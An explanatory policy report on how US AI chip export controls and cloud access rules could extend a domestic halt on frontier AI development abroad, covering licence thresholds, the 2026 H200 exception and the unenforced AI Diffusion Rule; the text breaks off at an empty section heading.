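# Chip export controls and cloud access rules as ways to extend a domestic AI halt abroad

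## Why a halt in one country raises the question of foreign compute

Export controls and cloud access rules are both ways for a government to withhold computing power, or compute. US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before shipping advanced processors to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Cloud access rules cover chips that aren't shipped, by governing who may rent a data centre's processors and use them over a network. The US began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the aim was to keep the hardware for very large AI training runs away from US adversaries.

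The same rules may have a second use. Some people in and around the US AI industry now want the government to be able to slow or stop the development of the most capable models. A domestic halt is a legally required stop or slowdown within one country. A US halt would bind the frontier developers under US law, meaning the companies training models at or near the highest current capability. A company in Beijing could still go on training, overtake the Americans, and build the system Congress wanted to prevent.

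Opponents of AI regulation often argue that a country that slows down alone will fall behind its rivals, and some supporters of regulation agree. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that it was "absolutely correct" that China would "jump ahead and beat us" if the United States slowed down. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to keep the option of restraint, but sees the same risk. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that lasting restraint of almost any kind therefore needs international verification. A government that has no verifiable agreement, or none yet, is left with denying rivals the hardware.

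How soon a foreign developer would overtake US companies depends on the present lead. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026, puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the present lead suggests because Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and practise distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A halt would dry up both sources. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate from November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. These figures are informed judgments, not measurements, and they describe a China already subject to US chip controls. The question for a halt is how far keeping or tightening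 those controls could extend the year China would need to catch up.

### Stops, speed limits and bans

Some of the best-known texts on an AI halt stop short of proposing one. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not call for a slowdown. They went to the government partly because of competition between countries. According to the text that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, every company and every country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

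A full halt would end all work that makes frontier models more capable, including models that companies keep for internal use. The AI Futures Project describes a simple way to enforce one. The government would require each company to use all its compute to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies would still earn money. They could also make those models cheaper to run and might stockpile training data for use after the halt, so progress would not stop completely. The group regards this as a stopgap until more precise rules are ready.

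Amodei favours a speed limit, which lets AI development continue but with a delay. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Under the outlined law, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November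 to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The AI Futures Project has floated a much stricter version, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research.

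A ban on AI systems with specified capabilities may leave work on less capable systems legal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had written its rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September 2026 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban as permanent and the pause as temporary. For the rest of the world, the bill would make it US policy to seek agreements, work with allies and use "policies such as export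 controls", but the sponsors' summary does not specify which exports.

An earlier draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), is more exact on that point. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains and the effects of the data centres themselves. From the day of enactment, the Commerce Department would also have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. The ban would apply to allies on the same terms as China. The draft would not restrict training, so US developers could keep training models in their existing data centres. It is still a rare example of a bill that directly ties a domestic halt to denying other countries hardware. This pairing is disputed, because denying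 them hardware may also make an agreement harder to reach.

### Why compute is the lever

Developing a frontier model takes ideas, data, code and compute. Ideas spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs. Data and code are easy to copy, and so is a finished model. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models, the numbers that make up the trained system, come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To keep any of these from crossing a border, a government would have to monitor a very large number of people and connections.

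AI chips are physical objects that can be counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists other properties that make them a point of control: they are highly specialised, developers cannot do without them, their supply chain is concentrated, and governments can restrict access to them. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 processors, whereas a cluster of only a few can run the model afterwards. Chip controls therefore have a fair chance of obstructing training but very little chance of obstructing the use of an existing model. This suits a halt, provided that the controls take effect before a foreign developer has trained the model in question.

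Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits export controls with a major part in the US lead. Anthropic has a stake in this view because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, but people who want Anthropic itself stopped also regard compute as the thing to control, and Barnett's plan for restraint depends entirely on controlling compute.

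The supply chain is narrow at almost every stage. Nvidia, a US company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the manufacturing stages. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to its memory. Three firms make this stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Server makers assemble the chips into racks, and cloud companies buy many of these and rent out access to them. By comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA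 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in the chip chain have one.

Most of these firms are not American. The US government's ability to restrict sales by TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers depends on their use of US technology and on their governments' consent, and export controls supporting a halt would need both for as long as it lasted. Meanwhile, China is building its own supply chain.

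### Measuring compute

The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP. Four quantities multiply to give it:

Training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Real training runs achieve only part of that peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. A developer that runs 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would perform roughly 3 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). That is three times the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on a model's provider, and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked.

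The same developer would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 293 days, or 29 days with 100,000 chips. Because total compute is proportional to both the number of chips and the time they run, a developer can in theory make up for missing chips by training for longer. A control that left a foreign developer with a tenth of the chips it wanted would turn a one-month run into a ten-month run. That delay might be enough to matter decisively in a halt of half a year, but not in one of five years. In practice, a shortage would slow the developer more than the formula suggests, because the developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Better methods would have the opposite effect by reducing the FLOP needed for a given capability, which the formula does not take into account.

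US chip rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), rather than counting the FLOP used in training runs. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip is handling. At 16 bits, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The rules multiply by bit length so that a chip's rating does not depend on which format its maker uses to quote its speed.

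Compute can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. Two chips with half the H100's performance make one H100-equivalent. The unit makes it possible to compare, say, a Chinese company's mix of Huawei and older Nvidia chips with an American company's newest racks. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10,000 H100-equivalents to correspond to about 10 megawatts of power, so the data-centre bill's 20-megawatt criterion would cover sites of roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it ignores how fast a chip reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip then on sale in China, was unsuitable for training but good for running models, a difference that a count of H100-equivalents doesn't show.

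### New chips, rented access and installed chips

A rule can act on compute at three points, and what it can achieve for a halt is different at each.

New chips are the easiest to control. They are made in a handful of plants, and Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten add that in the worst case governments could stop production altogether. But a refusal to sell works slowly. A foreign developer would still have all its existing chips on the day US training stops, though it could not expand its supply or replace chips as they wear out. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chips typically last only a few years.

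Rented compute is the quickest to cut off, because the cloud company keeps the chips and can close the customer's account. For this reason, Amodei, in the ChinaTalk interview, worried less about Chinese firms renting from Western clouds than about Chinese firms owning chips: "You can yank the access to the chips instantaneously". A developer that owns enough chips can make "model after model". The advantage of renting is lost if the government waits until training is finished, because the customer keeps the model. A domestic halt would also make foreign renting a more urgent problem, because US companies that had stopped training would have spare processors, and foreign developers might rent them unless the law forbade it.

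Export licences can do little to control chips that are already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small companies and some unknown. If a foreign developer already has enough chips in its own country to pass the point at which the Americans stopped, US restrictions on sales or cloud accounts will not prevent it from doing so.

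### When a control extends a halt

A control extends a US halt only if, for as long as the halt lasts, it keeps foreign developers from passing the level US developers had reached when they stopped. A control can do China a great deal of harm and still fail to do this. Whether it succeeds depends on how high that level was, how fast foreign developers are approaching it, and how long the halt lasts.

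During a full stop, the frontier barely moves and foreign developers get closer every month. If the AI Futures Project is right that China would take a year to catch up, a six-month stop might need no new controls, while a three-year stop would need controls that tripled the time China takes. Under a speed limit, the frontier keeps advancing, so controls only have to keep foreign developers from advancing faster than the slowed American developers. A wait of 60 to 90 days would recur with each significantly better model, so the losses might add up, even though each wait looks short beside a lead of six to twelve months and research with older models could continue in the meantime.

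In 2025, Amodei argued for export controls because a lead in AI would give the United States time to make its own systems safe. With a two-year lead, for example, it could spend six months on that work. Amodei estimates that the actual lead in November 2026 is at most one year.

A permanent ban on superintelligence is much harder to extend abroad through chip export controls and cloud access rules. The banned system would be more capable than today's most advanced systems, which gives more room at the start, but the controls would have to last indefinitely. Even a temporary moratorium could be very long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers are justifiably confident that they can proceed without catastrophe. That would give a foreign state time to build chip factories.

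## How US chip export controls work

The US chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify the goods, software and technology that need a licence, and for which destinations, users and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and enforces its decisions. A seller can usually ship a product without approval if it is not on the control list or needs no licence for the buyer's country.

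Suppose that in December 2026 a Taiwanese manufacturer wants to sell servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. Neither the seller nor the buyer is American, and the servers would travel straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. The manufacturer still needs a US licence, and BIS would probably refuse it.

### Classifying the chip

The manufacturer first has to classify the product. Every entry on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density:

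Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres

Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, which have either a TPP of at least 4,800 or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips that have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Without the density test, a chipmaker could stay under the TPP limit by selling small, efficient chips for buyers to combine in large numbers. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so the controls don't cover most gaming hardware.

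The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, more than three times the limit. That puts the chip in 3A090.a and the Taiwanese manufacturer's servers in 4A090.

### Destination, buyer and use

BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Advanced chips also need a licence for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for other national security and missile technology concerns. Since 19 November 2026, they have needed one for Malaysia too, so the manufacturer in the example needs a licence because of the servers' destination.

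The seller also needs a licence to ship servers anywhere outside the United States, even to Japan, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.

The EAR also restrict certain uses, such as military intelligence and nuclear weapons, and buyers named on BIS's Entity List. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on companies on the list to their affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of any Chinese company, whether or not it is on the Entity List.

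BIS and other agencies then review the application. They may apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it, or they may review it case by case, without that presumption. The Malaysian sale faces a presumption of denial because the buyer's parent is Chinese. The parent might have a better chance of approval if it had H200s sent from the United States to its own data centres in China, because BIS has allowed case-by-case review for such exports since January 2026.

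### Why a chip made in Taiwan needs a US licence

The US has jurisdiction over the servers through the foreign direct product rule, which brings goods made abroad under the EAR when US technology or equipment was used to make them. The rule covers an AI chip that meets the performance thresholds if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of such technology. TSMC's plants depend on US equipment, so the rule covers the advanced AI chips they produce even when the designer, the server maker and the buyer are all foreign.

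The foreign direct product rule makes the chip subject to the EAR. The seller must then check the destination, buyer and use to determine whether the sale needs a licence. A Taiwanese company selling H200 servers to a Japanese company would normally not need one, although the servers remain under US jurisdiction.

In 2022, the foreign direct product rule for AI chips covered only certain destinations. The AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, extended it to every country. BIS removed most of that plan in November 2026 but kept the rule's worldwide reach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the US government wanted to stop chip sales to more countries during a halt, it would therefore already have jurisdiction over most of the chips and would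 only have to add licence requirements.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when BIS began requiring export licences for advanced chips and the computers containing them. A chip needed a licence only if it passed both of two thresholds: a processing score equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's best chip on sale, the A100, exceeded the first by about 4 per cent. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower connections to other chips, and later the H800, a similarly modified H100. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

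In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection threshold and introduced a measure called performance density, so both chips required a licence. It also extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries and to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operated. These changes took effect in November 2023, about a year after the A800 went on sale.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its chip area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, also below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a TPP below 2,400. 3A090 therefore did not cover the H20, but the chip could read its memory faster than the H100, which made it useful for running models.

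In April 2025, the US government extended the controls by letter rather than by rewriting the thresholds again. It told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with comparable memory or connection speeds, to China and the other D:5 countries. In July, the government said that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

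For a halt, the speed of these corrections matters as much as where BIS finally set the limits. BIS took about a year to close the loophole that allowed A800 sales, and even longer to act on the H20. A delay that long during a US halt could last the whole year that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. However, the government acted on the H20 by letter, which shows that it can restrict a single product without writing a new rule.

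### The January 2026 exception for the H200

The H200 is far above the thresholds, and until 2026 BIS reviewed applications to sell it to China under a presumption of denial. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, implemented this by allowing case-by-case review of exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

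The H200, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, falls within the limits. AMD's competing MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just does. The memory bandwidth limit also addresses the weakness that the H20 had exposed.

An applicant has to meet a long list of conditions, several of which protect American customers. The exports must not delay any US order for the applicant's advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for US users. The total processing performance of the product sent to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

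Other conditions concern the buyer. Military and intelligence users must not receive the chips or use them remotely. The buyer must describe its physical security and explain how it checks its customers' identities. The applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users from seven countries, including China and Russia. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass on models trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence application. An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, on US soil, to confirm the chips' specifications.

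None of these conditions limits the size of a training run or the capability of the resulting model. An approved Chinese company could use its H200s to train a model more advanced than anything in the United States and still comply with the rule.

The testing requirement means chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China. On the day the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on such chips entering the country. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the two measures together as carrying out Trump's promise that the government would receive 25 per cent of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips on arrival. Shipments of the same chips to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial.

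### How many H200s China received

Washington approved AI chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. BIS does not publish the quantities in its licences, so the number of chips has to come from other evidence.

Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be 100,000. An estimate from Nvidia's accounts is similar. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Those sales were equal to about 2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion.

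Far more chips had left the United States without reaching Chinese data centres. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, but it has let some chips through. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, and adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

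The figure of 600,000 chips is less certain than the sales figures. At the same assumed prices, the chips would be worth at least $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter. If the figure is right, Nvidia must have recorded most of the sales in other quarters or not recorded them yet. It would also need to have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to US customers to keep that many exports within the January limit.

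On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the stop was permanent. The licences appear to remain in force, since there are no reports that BIS has revoked them and the changes that took effect on 19 November did not end case-by-case review.

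The chips in Hong Kong would be a serious problem for a US halt because they are already on Chinese territory. Even if Washington revoked every licence on the day US developers stopped, Beijing could admit the chips whenever it chose. If the ten approved companies shared them equally, each would get 60,000. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 60,000 chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order.

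### Overseas subsidiaries and five more countries

The headquarters test has applied since November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that requirement. Exporters then wondered whether they could sell those chips without a licence to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia.

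BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the licence requirement for these subsidiaries was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. BIS told data centre operators acting in good faith that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, because a local name and address may conceal a Chinese parent.

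Sellers and officials cannot always identify a buyer's parent company, and a buyer with no Chinese parent may still pass chips on. Moving controlled chips to a forbidden user or place is called diversion. In November 2026, BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who owns the buyer. BIS describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also restricts the use of chips abroad to serve Chinese companies over a network.

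Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports the transactions. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

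### An H20, an H200 and a B200 in December 2026

Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, about 2.3 times that of the H200 and 15 times that of the H20. The table shows how the rules apply to the three chips, assuming the Malaysian and French buyers have no foreign parent and do not use the chips to serve Chinese companies.

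| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Buyer in China | Malaysian buyer in Malaysia | French buyer in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence, under the 2025 letter to Nvidia | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Licence; case-by-case review if exported from the US under the January conditions, otherwise presumption of denial | Licence | No licence |
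| B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence | No licence |

The entry for the H20 assumes that the 2025 letter is still in force. The chip is well within the January limits, but the January conditions also cap exports at half of a product's US shipments. Nvidia made the H20 for China, and if it has no US shipments, the cap is zero. The H20 may therefore be harder to license under the published conditions than the H200, even though it is the weakest of the three chips and the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful.

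The B200 exceeds both January limits. To make it eligible, Nvidia would have to slow its memory and cut its processing performance by more than 40 per cent.

### Who could still buy chips during a US halt

A halt by US developers would not change the licence tests, which depend on the chip, the country, the buyer and broad categories of use such as military intelligence. No test compares the buyer's models with the best American models. For China, a government would mainly need to end case-by-case review for the H200. BIS could do this quickly, because US export control law lets it issue such rules without advance notice or public comment. New Nvidia chips would then face a presumption of denial throughout China, apart from any H20s the government chose to license.

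A halt might make the January exception easier to use, if BIS left it in place. US developers who had stopped training might order fewer chips, and sellers could then more easily show that exports to China did not delay American orders. Those exports would still be limited to half of US shipments. US demand would probably fall less under a speed limit, because developers would keep training between waits.

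If the United States halted frontier training, developers in most other countries could still buy advanced US chips. A French or Japanese company, for example, could order B200s without a US licence and use them to train a model that would be illegal to train in the United States. This may matter little in a short halt, because few companies outside the United States and China are close to the frontier today. In a long halt, investors and researchers would have a reason to move to countries where frontier training was still legal, and the present rules would let them equip new data centres there.

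American companies might also move their own training abroad. The five-country requirement exempts buyers with a US parent, so a US developer could install the newest chips without a licence even in Malaysia or Brazil. Because the chip controls would not stop this, the law imposing the halt would itself have to cover US companies' foreign operations.

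## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide limit that was never enforced

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country and capped the computing power that most countries could import by the end of 2027. The limits would also have covered chips that US companies bought for their foreign data centres. This is the closest the United States has come to rationing frontier compute worldwide. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule two days earlier.

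BIS feared that advanced models could help people without specialist training build weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected the same models to bring large economic benefits when vetted companies ran them securely. It therefore designed the rule to control where the largest clusters of chips went, rather than to support a halt or limit how many chips the industry built.

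### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in top-tier countries could buy any number of chips for use there under a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces individual licences. The bottom tier contained Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, where sales of the most powerful chips still faced a presumption of denial.

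Every other country was in the middle tier. The think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. A company's tier depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it was located, so an Indian company could not use the exception to equip a data centre in France.

### Quotas for the middle tier

Each middle-tier country, whatever its size, had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences up to that amount and refuse them beyond it. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government could get up to twice as much by giving Washington formal assurances. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the allocation. The research firm Rhodium Group pointed out in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that chips below the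 control thresholds, such as the H20, did not count either.

A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and according to CSIS these chips did not count against the national cap. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. But unrelated companies each had their own allowance. Ten of them buying the maximum for three years would have imported about 51,000 H100s, as many as the national cap allowed.

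Because BIS set the caps in TPP, they allowed fewer chips if the chips were more powerful. CSIS calculated that a cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s would allow only about 22,000 B200s, or 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s, and warned that caps that looked generous would soon become restrictive. The total processing power allowed would have stayed the same, but a capped country's share of the world's total would have shrunk as other countries installed more compute.

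### Trusted data centre operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, an operator that BIS has vetted and allows to receive chips without a licence for each order. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) states that these chips did not count against the national cap.

Companies based in the top tier could apply for a universal authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), found no precedent for such a location requirement in US export rules.

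Companies based in the middle tier could apply for a national authorisation, one country at a time. Each authorised company had its own cap in each country, which was set to rise from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS chose these amounts to keep the companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

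Both authorisations required operators to meet the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services, vet their staff, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and house their servers in areas without windows. Twice a year, operators had to tell BIS how many controlled chips they had and where, and those with a national authorisation also had to list their customers.

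### Model weights and training

BIS also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Sending these weights abroad required a licence, with a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the top tier. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) that no model had yet reached the threshold.

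The rule exempted published models, as well as closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one. The threshold would therefore rise as published models improved. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over the weights of closed models trained abroad if the developer had used chips under US jurisdiction. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would know of this claim or submit to it.

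The rule also restricted training directly. Without BIS's permission, a validated operator could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the top tier, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company based outside it. Buyers using the exception for allies had to promise not to rent out chips in this way either. Such a condition would be directly useful in a halt, and the January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China include nothing similar. But the AI Diffusion Rule did not apply the same ban to middle-tier companies that bought chips under the national cap or through small orders. BIS could have added the ban to licences for purchases under the cap, but small orders needed no licence.

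### How large a training run the quotas allowed

Running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak speed for 90 days, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. If a single developer had used a country's whole allocation, the largest 90-day run would therefore have been:

50,000 H100s × 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The table gives the same calculation for the other quotas.

| Quota | TPP (millions) | H100-equivalents | Largest 90-day run (FLOP) |
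|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one company, one year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| The same country with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| National authorisation, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| National authorisation, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 8.3 × 10^26 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

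By the standards of January 2025, the national cap would not have stopped frontier training. If a country had given all its chips to one developer, that developer could have passed the rule's own threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. No existing model had reached that threshold. In practice, the chips would have arrived over three years, and other companies would have wanted most of them. But a developer with a fifth of the allocation could still have performed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the level at which CSIS placed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023).

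The national cap would probably have become a greater obstacle each year. By 2027, BIS would have let a single authorised company own 320,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster BIS considered a year behind the frontier. A country's basic allocation was less than a sixth of that. A developer could have made up some of the difference by training for nine months, which would have tripled the size of its run. The cap would have slowed a determined middle-tier developer but would not have kept it from training powerful models.

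Authorised operators had enough compute for much larger runs, so the ban on training was what limited them. BIS could not have told from chip counts and customer lists whether an operator was obeying the ban. It would have had to inspect usage records, which the rule required operators to keep.

### Objections and replies

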